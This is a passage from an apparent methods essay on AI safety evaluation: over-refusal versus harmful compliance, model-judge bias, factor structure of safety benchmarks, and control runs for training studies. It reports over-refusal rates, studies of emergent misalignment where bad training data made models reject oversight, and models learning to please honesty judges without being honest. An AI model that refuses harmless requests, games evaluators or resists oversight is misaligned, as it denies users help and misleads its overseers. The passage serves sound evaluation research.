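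These definitions also explain when the two scores will be inversely related. Rearranging them gives $z(H) = d'/2 - c$ for the refusal score and $-z(F) = d'/2 + c$ for the over-refusal score. Across models, the covariance of the two is:

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\text{Var}(d') - \text{Var}(c)$$

The correlation is negative when models vary more in their willingness to refuse ($c$) than in half their discriminability ($d'/2$). If $d'$ and $c$ are unrelated, a correlation of −0.42 implies that willingness to refuse accounts for about 71% of the variance in each score, and more if the scores are noisy.

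*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and harmful compliance across 21 open models. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, so the two studies don't clearly conflict. The choice of models also affects the correlation. Airavata, a 7-billion-parameter Indian model, refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones, while Qwen 2.5 7B made each error less than 1% of the time. Models like these differ greatly in discriminability, which pushes the correlation up towards zero.

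Instructions mostly change the criterion. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer puts before a user's message). Average $c$ was 0.55 under prompts that stressed answering and 0.30 under prompts that stressed refusing, and it fell in all 13 models. Effects on $d'$ were smaller and less consistent. Training might improve discriminability more than a prompt can, which a developer can check by calculating $c$ and $d'$ before and after training.

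### Shared formats and model judges

The design of a bias benchmark can strongly affect rankings. If these benchmarks measured gender bias and racial bias, gender scores from two different benchmarks should correlate more strongly than gender and race scores from the same benchmark. Desai and colleagues found the reverse. The average correlation was 0.72 higher within benchmarks than between them.

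To study score formats, they took the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks and treated every pair as one data point. They then ran a regression that predicts each pair's correlation:

$$\rho_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{concept}} S_{ij} + \beta_{\text{format}} F_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

$S_{ij}$ is 1 if benchmarks $i$ and $j$ share a label, and $F_{ij}$ is 1 if they share a format. Each benchmark appears in many pairs, so the pairs aren't independent. The analysis therefore uses a partial Mantel test, which shuffles whole benchmarks to see how large a coefficient chance would produce.

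| How they classified formats | Effect of shared format | Effect of shared concept |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, free response with exact matching, or free response with a model judge | 0.275 | 0.138 |
| Model judge or no model judge | 0.526 | −0.058 |

With the three-way classification, a shared format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. With the two-way classification, a shared concept did not predict agreement.

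The second result depends heavily on which benchmarks exist. Model judges score all but one of the refusal benchmarks in the regression and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks, so judge scoring and refusal almost completely overlap. The exception, a multiple-choice test from SGBench, is the only benchmark that can show what happens to a refusal score without a judge. It correlated at about 0.5 with two reasoning tests and clustered with other multiple-choice tests. The regression also counts reasoning and comprehension as different concepts, although the capability labels barely differ, which lowers the concept coefficient further.

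Giving models the same questions in two formats avoids that problem. Gringras (2026) did this with 220 questions and five models in *Safety Under Scaffolding*. Switching from multiple choice to free-text answers scored by a model judge raised safety scores by 4.8 percentage points on BBQ and 19.6 points on a sycophancy test, but lowered MMLU scores by 9.2 points. This experiment can't separate the effect of writing an answer from the effect of the judge.

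When a developer uses the same test before and after training, a constant difference between formats cancels out, but a change in how the judge responds to the model does not. Suppose a developer measures a training run with five refusal or honesty tests, all scored by model judges. Averaging the results shrinks random error but leaves the method part of the gain, $\Delta M$, as large as before. If training teaches the model to open every reply with a warning, and judges tend to mark such replies as safe, all five scores can rise while the model gives the same harmful help. Agreement among the tests is then much weaker evidence than five independent confirmations.

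A second judge helps with some of this. Al Hasan and Biswas compared two judges from different families and found that over-refusal scores hardly depended on the judge, while harmful-compliance scores varied substantially. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also reports that judges gave contrasting verdicts on the same input and disagreed more on some safety criteria than on others. An improvement in harmful-compliance scores that appears with only one judge is therefore doubtful.

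When Desai and colleagues replaced their default judge on four benchmarks, all their main results held, including the effect of format. That rules out a quirk of one judge, but both judges could share a bias. A developer therefore also needs evidence from outside the format, such as a task scored by its end state, or a sample of replies rated by people who don't know which came from the trained model. The SGBench result suggests that a multiple-choice test is a less reliable check, because it may mostly measure whether the model can work out the right option.

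### Testing the label of a single benchmark

Desai and colleagues also devised a test of whether a benchmark has the wrong label. It compares the benchmark's average correlation with two groups, ignoring signs:

$$R = \overline{|\rho|}_{\text{proposed label}} - \overline{|\rho|}_{\text{current label}}$$

A positive $R$ favours the proposed label. For accuracy on BBQ, with bias as the current label and reasoning as the proposed one, $R$ was 0.15, with a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.23. This may be because bad reasoning can lead to the same wrong answers as bias. For example, a model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a biased model or one that reasons badly might answer "John".

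*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, reached the same conclusion with different methods. Ai2 analysed 100 open models on 16 benchmarks without specifying what any benchmark was meant to measure, and found two main dimensions, which it named general reasoning and safety. BBQ correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning and had almost no correlation with safety. This matters because developers rely on BBQ to measure bias. Desai and colleagues found that three of 11 major model releases from April 2025 to March 2026 reported BBQ accuracy, and for two of those three it was the only bias benchmark.

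OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, passed the test. Its $R$ against reasoning, knowledge and comprehension ranged from −0.62 to −0.52, so it clearly belonged with the other over-refusal benchmarks.

Anyone with a new benchmark can repeat the procedure, because Desai and colleagues have published their models' scores and answers on Hugging Face:

1. Write down the benchmark's intended label and the most plausible rival.
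2. Run the benchmark on as many of the 53 models as possible, choosing several families.
3. Compute its rank correlation with each published benchmark under the two labels, leaving out the new benchmark itself.
4. Average the absolute correlations for each label and subtract to get $R$.
5. Get a 95% interval for $R$ by resampling whole model families 5,000 times.

The published data have no honesty label, so the developer of an honesty test would first have to run other honesty tests, such as MASK, on the same models.

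$R$ alone can mislead, so the two averages and the signs of the correlations also matter. A test that correlates at 0.3 with one bias benchmark and −0.3 with another gets an average absolute correlation of 0.3, the same as a test that correlates at 0.3 with both. Noise also raises the averages, since two unrelated benchmarks would have an average absolute correlation of about 0.11 across 53 independent models. If the benchmarks under the current label don't agree with each other, even a good new one will have a low average with them. Bias benchmarks are such a group, so a positive $R$ for BBQ is stronger evidence that it depends on reasoning than that the other bias benchmarks measure bias any better.

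### Loose labels and missing validation

The labels are the weakest part of the study, as Desai and colleagues acknowledge. Many benchmark papers give only a vague description of what they measure, so two benchmarks labelled "refusal" may be designed to measure different things. Some traits may also combine unrelated parts, just as the Apgar score for newborns combines five signs that need not rise and fall together. Low correlations between benchmarks with the same safety label can therefore reflect a broad concept, a poor test, or measurement error, which the study doesn't correct for.

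The comparisons between labels also don't remove the effect of general ability, which may drive scores on many benchmarks at once. Desai and colleagues suggest finding the main direction in which models differ and subtracting it from each benchmark's scores before comparing benchmarks. That might separate reasoning from knowledge, but for safety tests it could also remove part of a real disposition, as with partial correlations.

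Better definitions would have to come from the people who build benchmarks. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, often in alignment benchmarks that used terms such as "harmlessness". Only 53.4% offered any evidence of validity, even counting authors' arguments that their design captured what users want. 35.2% compared their results with other benchmarks of something similar, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately. The review also leaves out benchmarks that AI companies released without publishing at a conference.

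## How many separate traits benchmark scores contain

When researchers sorted benchmarks by their stated aims, the benchmarks within many safety groups had little in common. Researchers can also ignore the labels and use the scores to estimate how many separate traits they contain. Those traits determine the rows of a multitrait-multimethod matrix. If alignment is one trait, a developer can average honesty and refusal tests into a single score, but if it is several, that average can rise while honesty falls. Similarly, any hard exam can serve as a control for capability only if capability is one trait.

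### Counting factors

Exploratory factor analysis looks for a small number of factors that can reproduce the correlations among a set of benchmarks. Unlike in confirmatory factor analysis, the analyst doesn't state in advance which benchmark depends on which factor. The procedure has five steps:

1. Correlate every benchmark with every other across models.
2. Decide how many factors to extract.
3. Find the loadings that best reproduce the correlations. In symbols, $R \approx L\Phi L^\top + \Psi$, where $R$ holds the observed correlations, $L$ the loadings, $\Phi$ the correlations between factors, and $\Psi$ the variance that belongs to each benchmark alone.
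4. Rotate the solution. Many tables of loadings reproduce $R$ equally well, so software picks one in which each benchmark loads on as few factors as possible. An oblique rotation lets the factors correlate, which suits traits such as honesty and reasoning.
5. Check the fit, then name the factors after the benchmarks that load on them.

Parallel analysis is a common rule for step 2. It uses the eigenvalues of the correlation table, which measure the variance along each uncorrelated direction. Random data also produce some eigenvalues above 1, because unrelated columns correlate a little by chance. The analyst therefore simulates many random data tables of the same size as the real one and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than 95% of the random ones at the same rank.

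*One Capability or Many?* provides an example with 12 benchmarks and 96 model configurations, where a configuration is one model at one reasoning setting:

| Rank | Observed eigenvalue | 95th percentile in random data | Keep? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.53 | 1.79 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.91 | 1.57 | No |

The 12 eigenvalues add up to 12, so the first direction accounts for $9.53/12 = 79.4\%$ of all the variance. The 74.5% reported for the first factor of the same data is instead a share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common when the analyst extracts three factors. With one factor, that share would be 100% for any data. Percentages from different studies are comparable only if they use the same denominator and the same number of factors.

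### Eight safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. They fitted the two-parameter logistic formula separately to each benchmark to estimate each model's level on it. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores.

A single factor explained 47% of the variance between models but fitted the data badly. Its RMSEA, a measure of misfit that should be below about 0.06, was 0.32. Two factors explained 69% of the variance, and three explained 77%. The CFI, which measures how much better a solution fits than assuming the scores are uncorrelated, should exceed 0.95. It was 0.88 for two factors and 0.97 for three.

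There is strong evidence for more than one factor, but weaker evidence for exactly three. One version of parallel analysis kept three factors and another kept two. The fit was never close as measured by RMSEA. The three-factor model is also very flexible, with 21 adjustable values to fit only 28 correlations. In a separate analysis of 5,055 individual questions, two dimensions predicted new models' answers much better than one, and three did somewhat better again, but two scored best on a criterion that penalises complexity. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat "at least two" as the firm conclusion.

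The benchmarks fell into these groups:

| Factor | Benchmark | Intended to test | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Model judge |
| | SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model |
| | AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Model judge |
| | OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | Answering harmless requests | Model judge |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | Text-similarity program |
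| | Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | String matching |
| | Health-ORSC | Handling contextual harm | String matching |

Refusal strictness correlated at 0.01 with truthfulness and 0.65 with contextual harm. Knowing how readily a model refuses therefore barely helps predict its level on the truthfulness factor.

Two placements are odd. Do-Not-Answer consists of requests that a model should refuse, yet it groups with TruthfulQA. AdvBench also tests refusal, but it groups with a health benchmark instead of with HarmBench. The scoring methods in the last column may explain these placements, because the factors line up with them. Every test on the first factor is scored by a language model, and both tests on the third are scored by string matching, which looks for set phrases in a reply. Some of what looks like a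 difference between traits may therefore be a method effect. Rescoring the existing AdvBench replies with HarmBench's judge would test this. If AdvBench then grouped with the refusal tests, the "contextual harm" factor would mostly reflect how its tests are scored.

The second and third factors also depend on two benchmarks each, so each relies heavily on a single correlation (0.52 and 0.58). Because none of the eight benchmarks tests capability, the analysis can't show whether "truthfulness" is a disposition or partly knowledge. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the factor names as summaries of loading patterns, not necessarily validated constructs.

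### What a single safety score would measure

Even with these doubts, the results are evidence against using a single "safety score". The eight benchmarks have an average correlation of only 0.10 with each other. By the standard formula for combining equally good measures, their average would have a reliability of $8 \times 0.10 / (1 + 7 \times 0.10) = 0.47$ as a measure of one trait. Some pairs are negatively correlated, such as AHB and TruthfulQA (−0.56).

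Reversing a benchmark's scale can make a combined score more consistent without making a higher score more desirable. Scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard have an average correlation of −0.18 when higher means safer or more helpful behaviour on each. With OR-Bench-Hard reversed, the average correlation rises to 0.78. The combined score is then a good measure of strictness, but a model can raise it by refusing harmless requests. Factor analysis can't determine how much over-refusal a developer should accept in exchange for fewer harmful answers, because that is a value judgement.

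### Is capability one trait?

Early studies disagreed about how many traits benchmark scores contain. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* analysed 29 models on 27 tasks in 2023 and found three factors, which it named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Correlations between the factors ranged from 0.22 to 0.51. Two tests that safety researchers use, BBQ and TruthfulQA, loaded on the reasoning factor at about 1.0, slightly higher than a set of school mathematics problems did.

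The apparent evidence that BBQ and TruthfulQA measure reasoning comes mostly from two models. The two largest InstructGPT models scored 3.58 and 3.11 on the reasoning factor, and the next best model scored 1.04. Those two models account for 78% of the variance in reasoning, calculated by squaring and adding the published scores. Any test on which they did unusually well would load on the same factor. The overall fit was also poor, with a CFI of 0.70 and an RMSEA of 0.26.

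A year later, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* used a much larger sample. Ilić and Gignac took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They found one general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance across 12 tests, compared with the usual 40 to 50% in people. They also found a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge, but not the four abilities they had expected from a theory of human intelligence.

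Scores on newer benchmarks also correlate strongly. The research group Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) builds on this pattern by placing models and benchmarks on one numerical scale, and Epoch AI uses this approach for its capabilities index.

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI used principal component analysis to look for what a single capability scale leaves out. The first component explained about half the variance and gave positive weight to every benchmark listed. The second was only borderline significant in a parallel analysis. It gave positive weight to computer-use and agentic tasks, and negative weight to video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it were all versions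 of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness".

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on very different tasks, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The second component is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on agentic coding didn't make its models exceptional at mathematics.

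Correlations between benchmarks also depend on which models are compared. Epoch AI notes that scores correlate more strongly when the models span a wide range of release dates, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analysed 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and found that the first component's share of the variance peaked and then declined. On one set of four benchmarks, it fell from 92% to 64%. If that trend holds, a single capability score will capture less of the difference between new models than it did between old ones.

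### Does the general factor stand for model size?

Kearns argues, in a thesis analysing 4,395 models on 19 reasoning and language tasks, that the general factor is largely a proxy for model size. In an ordinary factor analysis, the first factor accounted for 72% of the common variance, and model size explained about 47% of the differences in models' scores on that factor.

Kearns then built what the thesis calls a structured capabilities model. In this statistical model, each capability depends partly on the logarithm of the number of parameters, and benchmark scores depend on the capabilities plus error. It also transforms accuracy to allow for guessing and for the ceiling at 100%. Apart from scaling constants, the transformation is:

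$$B' = \log\frac{B - c}{1 - B}$$

Here $B$ is accuracy and $c$ is the accuracy expected from guessing. With four options per question, accuracies of 50%, 75% and 95% become −0.69, 0.69 and 2.64, so a rise from 75% to 95% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 75%.

The dominant factor disappeared, which Kearns takes as evidence that it was a proxy for scale. But the thesis also reports what happened with the transformation alone:

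| Accuracy | Model size | Largest factors' shares of common variance |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | Left out | 72%, 16% |
| Transformed | Left out | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Transformed | Included | 41%, 36%, 14% |

The factor had split before the analysis included size. Adding size improved two criteria that balance fit against complexity, so size belongs in the statistical model, but it didn't remove the dominant factor.

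A simpler calculation in the thesis gives better evidence about size. When Kearns subtracted from each score the part that model size predicts, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size explains some of the agreement between tasks, but most of it remains. Parameter count is also an imperfect measure of scale, because models of the same size can train on very different amounts of data. Capability scores are therefore a better control for capability than parameter counts.

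### When two tests of validity disagree

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu examined whether economic benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work and tasks done with tools, measure anything distinct from academic ones. Zhu fixed the hypotheses in advance and applied two tests to the 12 benchmarks, four of them economic.

In the structural test, the economic benchmarks did not form their own factor. Parallel analysis kept only one factor, both before and after an adjustment for release date. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the economic benchmarks loaded on the same one, but so did a hard coding test and a test of broad knowledge.

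The predictive test hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted it from the other 11. The average of those 11 scores explained 77.1% of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factor scores explained 80.8%. Using the three factors instead of the average reduced mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), so by this test one general score misses some of the predictable variance.

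The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the three factors also improved predictions of the eight other benchmarks, by slightly more on average than for the economic ones. The improvement is therefore evidence that the whole set contains more than one dimension, not that the economic benchmarks have a dimension of their own. It held for two kinds of linear regression but reversed for two decision-tree methods, which predicted less accurately.

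The structural test, for its part, can miss traits that really are distinct. Suppose four economic benchmarks correlate at 0.85 with each other, eight academic ones correlate at 0.80 with each other, and the two groups correlate at 0.72. After correction for measurement error, the two traits correlate at $0.72/\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.80} = 0.87$. The second eigenvalue, $\lambda$, is the smaller solution of:

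$$(1 + 3 \times 0.85 - \lambda)(1 + 7 \times 0.80 - \lambda) = 4 \times 8 \times 0.72^2$$

This gives $\lambda = 0.73$, below the threshold of 1.57, so parallel analysis would keep only one factor even though the data contain two by design. With the correlations inside each group unchanged, it would keep the second factor only if the two traits correlated below about 0.68. With an unlimited number of models, the threshold would fall to 1, but the traits would still have to correlate below about 0.81.

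An honesty trait that correlates at 0.70 with reasoning, as in the invented matrix, could easily fail to appear as a separate factor in a parallel analysis. Finding only one factor is therefore poor evidence that an honesty benchmark measures only capability. Confirmatory factor analysis is a better way to test whether the two traits are separate, because it estimates the correlation between them directly.

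For a claim about alignment, I think a predictive test is more useful, but it needs a different target from Zhu's. Predicting an honesty benchmark from capability benchmarks can't separate a real disposition from noise, because capability scores predict neither. The developer should instead predict some other honest behaviour:

1. Choose a behaviour that an honest model should show, in a different format, such as reporting its own mistakes during a task.
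2. Predict it from capability and refusal scores, and measure the error on model families left out of the fit.
3. Add the honesty score and see whether the error shrinks.
4. Repeat step 3 with an extra capability test in place of the honesty test.

Random noise in the honesty score won't systematically improve predictions for new families. Including refusal scores guards against mistaking general caution for honesty. The fourth step is needed because an imperfect capability score removes only part of capability's effect, as with partial correlations. The honesty test should improve predictions more than another exam does. Success would support the benchmark, not any particular training method.

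### Naming the disposition and matching the control

A developer should report a gain in the disposition tested, such as "fewer lies under pressure", rather than a gain in "alignment". Short tests can provide separate scores. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a 25-question test for each of their three factors. On new models, the short tests' rankings correlated at 0.94, 0.83 and 0.89 with those from the full benchmarks.

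The capability control should use the same skills as the disposition test, ideally on the same material:

| Disposition | Main skill involved | Matching control |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping to its own answers under pressure | Factual knowledge | The same questions without pressure |
| Refusing harmful requests | Recognising harm | Labelling the same requests as harmful or harmless |
| Refusing harmful tasks as an agent | Planning and using tools | Harmless versions of the same tasks |
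| Acting on morally relevant facts | Finding the facts in a long text | Questions about those facts |

A general exam score is a particularly poor control for the capability of agents. In Zhu's three-factor solution, a graduate-level science exam loaded 0.95 on one factor and almost zero on the factor with most of the agent tasks. Epoch AI's second component likewise separates agent skills from the general score. An agent-safety score adjusted only for exam results, as in the audit of agent-safety benchmarks, can therefore still reflect skill with tools.

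## Testing a training method before and after

A good control for capability makes a benchmark easier to interpret, but a developer who has just trained a model needs to know what the training changed. Differences between individuals are a poor guide to changes within one, as with typing speed and accuracy. *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* traces such mismatches mainly to a shared resource. A rich developer can afford more training of every kind, but within one training run of fixed length, each honesty example replaces a reasoning example.

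A benchmark's correlation with capability can therefore mislead about a training run in either direction. Suppose an honesty test scores the share of all questions that a model answers truthfully under pressure. That is the share it knows, multiplied by the share of those that it answers truthfully. An agent-safety test scores the share of harmful tasks that an agent doesn't complete, which is 100% minus the share it attempts multiplied by its success rate. Here are three invented models, and model B again after training:

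| | Knows the answer | Truthful when it knows | Honesty score | Attempts harmful tasks | Succeeds when it tries | Agent-safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 60% | 24 | 90% | 40% | 64 |
| Model B | 60% | 60% | 36 | 60% | 60% | 64 |
| Model C | 80% | 60% | 48 | 45% | 80% | 64 |
| Model B after training | 60% | 80% | 48 | 60% | 40% | 76 |

Across models A, B and C, the honesty score correlates perfectly with knowledge, so it would fail the check from *Safetywashing*. The agent-safety score is the same at every level of skill, so it would pass. Training then raises both of model B's scores by 12 points. The model knows no more than before, so the honesty gain comes entirely from a change in disposition. The agent-safety gain comes entirely from lost skill, because the agent attempts just as many harmful tasks but fails at more of them.

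### The runs to compare

To separate these explanations, the developer trains copies of the same starting model in different ways and measures every copy before and after:

| Run | Content | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Method under test | The honesty training | The total change |
| Control training | The same prompts, amount and settings, without the honesty content | The effect of training as such |
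| Capability-only training | Facts or reasoning problems that should leave dispositions alone | How far the honesty score moves when only competence changes |
| Positive control | Training or a prompt known to shift honesty | Whether the tests can detect a shift |
| No training, measured twice | – | Random error in the measurements |

The closest published design, in Kaplan's (2026) *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tests for harm rather than improvement. Kaplan trained two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions. The share of subtly harmful answers varied across training runs from none to all, and the run with only correct answers was the control. Another language model then judged whether the trained models refused harmful requests, accepted human oversight, and declined resources or powers that their tasks didn't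 require.

In the control run, which used only correct advice, Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points, and Qwen's, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, fell by 31 points. Without that run, anyone comparing the models before and after training on harmful advice would have attributed these drops to the harmful advice too.

The control also has to match closely. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, studied emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad data makes a model misbehave on unrelated matters. They trained eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause it, and again on matched controls with good answers. On a scale where 0 is no change and 1 is the worst possible result, the bad data caused an average shift of 0.233 and the controls −0.023. Twelve of the controls used the same prompts as the bad data,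 but the one for insecure code shared only the topic and format. In one model, it caused a shift of 0.275, three times as large as the shift from any other control.

In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its answers, a control run can use random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, describes an experiment in which correct rewards raised the mathematics score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 29.1 points and random rewards raised it by 21.4. Nearly three quarters of the gain therefore didn't depend on rewarding right answers. Models from the Llama and OLMo2 families improved little or got worse under random rewards, so a control run on one base model can't replace one on another. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found a difference even between two checkpoints of the same OLMo-2 model, one of which gained more than the other from identical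 replies and identical random rewards.

Results also vary between runs that differ only in the random seed, the number that sets the order of the data and other chance details. In *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability* (2026), the difference in capability between two ways of arranging the training was −0.024 with one seed, and +0.061 and +0.070 with two others. Estimating the difference to within about ±0.027 would have taken 17 seeds. Adding test questions doesn't reduce the variation between seeds. If gains have a standard deviation of 3 points across seeds, the result of a single run has a standard error of at least 3 points, while averaging nine runs reduces that part of the error to 1 point.

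### Checking that the tests can detect a change

Without a positive control, a developer can't interpret a result of "no change". One of Domingues and colleagues' models, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed on any dataset, with an average shift of 0.001. Two of the datasets directly trained hallucination and sycophancy, yet even those behaviours didn't shift, at least on subjects outside the training data. Domingues and colleagues suspect that their training technique, which adjusts a small set of added weights, reached too little of this model's unusual architecture. The result is therefore poor evidence about the model's dispositions, including whether it resists bad training.

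Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) apply a similar check in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They tried to raise each of 24 traits in three models by prompting or training, and excluded the 24 of 240 attempts that didn't move the intended trait. For a developer, the easiest positive control is a model shifted by prompting, like those Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used. Prompts of graded strength are better than a single strong prompt because they also show how small a shift the test can detect.

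Kaplan reports the minimum detectable drift, the smallest change that a test would detect 80% of the time. It equals 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for a 5% significance test and 0.84 for the 80% detection rate. With 30 questions in six wordings each, the self-interest test could detect a drift of about 3 points in Qwen with reasoning, and about 6.5 to 11 points in Qwen without reasoning and in Llama. Kaplan also sampled every model's answers twice with nothing changed in between. The two samples typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, as expected by chance.

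Every trait needs at least two methods of measurement, as in the multitrait-multimethod matrix. For models that can reason before answering, the reasoning setting is part of the method. When three quarters of the medical answers in training were harmful, Qwen's self-interest score with reasoning on was only 1.2 points below that of the control run, a difference within chance. With reasoning off, the same weights scored 30.4 points lower, and harmful answers to new medical questions went from 2% to 42%. A developer who tested only the default setting would have concluded that the training did nothing. The same could happen with honesty training, in either direction, so the design should include both settings.

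### A worked example

Suppose a developer runs honesty training, control training and capability-only training on several base models with several seeds each, and gets these average changes in points:

| | Honesty, judged text | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty training | +9 | +3 |
| Control training | +2 | +1 |
| Capability-only training | +8 | +5 |

Honesty training raised the honesty score by 7 points more than control training did, and the reasoning score by 2 points more. To estimate how much of the 7 points came from competence, the developer turns to the capability-only runs. Compared with control training, they raised reasoning by 4 points and honesty by 6, or 1.5 points of honesty per point of reasoning. Writing $H$ and $R$ for the honesty and reasoning scores and $k$ for that rate:

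$$\text{remaining gain} = (\Delta H_{\text{method}} - \Delta H_{\text{control}}) - k\,(\Delta R_{\text{method}} - \Delta R_{\text{control}})$$

$$= (9 - 2) - 1.5 \times (3 - 1) = 4$$

Competence accounts for 3 of the 7 points, and 4 remain.

The adjustment adds uncertainty of its own. Say the standard errors are 1.2 for the 7 points of honesty, 0.8 for the 2 points of reasoning and 0.4 for the rate of 1.5. If these errors are independent, the standard error of the remaining gain is:

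$$\sqrt{1.2^2 + 1.5^2 \times 0.8^2 + 2^2 \times 0.4^2} = 1.9$$

The 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 7.7, so the gain is only just distinguishable from zero. Treating the 3-point correction as exact would have given a narrower interval, 1.6 to 6.4, with its lower end further from zero. In practice, the errors aren't independent because all the estimates share the same control runs. Resampling whole runs and recalculating all the estimates each time accounts for this dependence.

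The 4 points could still be a method effect, since they all come from free text graded by a model judge. The developer therefore also measures honesty by end state. An agent makes a mistake during a task, and a program checks whether the agent's final log discloses it. Here are two ways that could turn out, if capability-only training raises this score by 1 point per point of reasoning:

| | Judged text | End state, if it agrees | End state, if it doesn't |
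|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty training | +9 | +7 | +3 |
| Control training | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| Explained by competence | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Remaining gain | 4 | 4 | 0 |

If the end-state measure shows the same result, the developer can reasonably report an alignment gain, meaning that the model became more honest in conversation and about its own mistakes by more than extra training or competence explains. A program scores the end-state measure, so a judge's taste in prose can't account for that result.

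If only the judged score rises, the most likely explanation is that the model learned to write in a way that judges mark as honest. The developer should then check the positive control. If a prompt that calls for candour raised the end-state score by 10 points, the test can detect gains and probably didn't miss a large one. If the prompt had no effect either, the end-state test may be too blunt to show whether the training worked. Honesty in conversation and honesty about one's own mistakes may also be different dispositions, and the training may have changed only one. In all these cases, the developer can claim only "higher judged honesty in conversation, not confirmed in tasks".

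### Noise in change scores

Subtracting one score from another removes what the two have in common, which is mostly signal, and keeps the errors of both. If the scores before and after are equally spread out, the reliability of the change score is:

$$\rho_D = \frac{\rho_{11} + \rho_{22} - 2\rho_{12}}{2 - 2\rho_{12}}$$

Here $\rho_{11}$ and $\rho_{22}$ are the reliabilities of the test before and after training, and $\rho_{12}$ is the correlation between the two sets of scores. For two reliabilities of 0.9 and a before-after correlation of 0.8:

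$$\rho_D = \frac{0.9 + 0.9 - 1.6}{2 - 1.6} = \frac{0.2}{0.4} = 0.5$$

Half of the variation in the changes is therefore random error, even though each test is 90% reliable. *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research* considers this a serious argument against change scores, but acknowledges a recent counter-argument that they can be acceptable when true changes vary a lot compared with the errors.

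Low reliability makes it hard to say which models gained more than others, but it doesn't prevent a precise estimate of the average gain. *Beyond classical metrics* notes that even a perfect measure can produce change scores with a reliability near zero when everyone changes by the same amount. For example, if the training made every model exactly 4 points more honest, the reliability would be zero because the true changes wouldn't vary, yet averaging over enough runs would find the 4 points.

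Comparing a model's starting score with its gain is especially likely to mislead. A model that scores low by bad luck before training will probably score higher afterwards, so starting scores and gains correlate negatively even if the training has no effect. *Most evidence for the compensation account of cognitive training is unreliable* calculates that the correlation between starting score and gain is −0.71 when the before and after scores are unrelated and equally variable. If the two scores instead correlate at 0.8, the same formula gives $-\sqrt{(1-0.8)/2} = -0.32$, so a correlation of −0.32 doesn't by itself show that the method helps the least honest models most.

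### Adjusting for a capability that training changed

The worked example takes its rate of 1.5 from runs that deliberately changed competence. Replacing those runs with a regression on the pooled honesty and control runs requires fewer runs but can give a badly wrong answer, because honesty training itself affects reasoning. The regression would predict each run's honesty gain from its reasoning gain and from whether it received honesty training.

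Suppose some seeds are luckier than others, and each unit of luck, $U$, adds 1 point to a run's reasoning gain and 2 points to its honesty gain. Reasoning has no effect on honesty. With $m = 1$ for honesty training and $m = 0$ for control training, let the gains be:

$$\Delta R = 2m + U, \qquad \Delta H = 4m + 2U$$

The true effect of the method on honesty is 4 points. But substituting $U = \Delta R - 2m$ into the second equation gives $\Delta H = 2\,\Delta R$, so the regression will attribute the whole honesty gain to reasoning and none to the method. This happens because the regression compares runs with equal reasoning gains. A control run that gained 2 points of reasoning was lucky, and that luck also raised its honesty score, while an honesty run that gained 2 points was ordinary.

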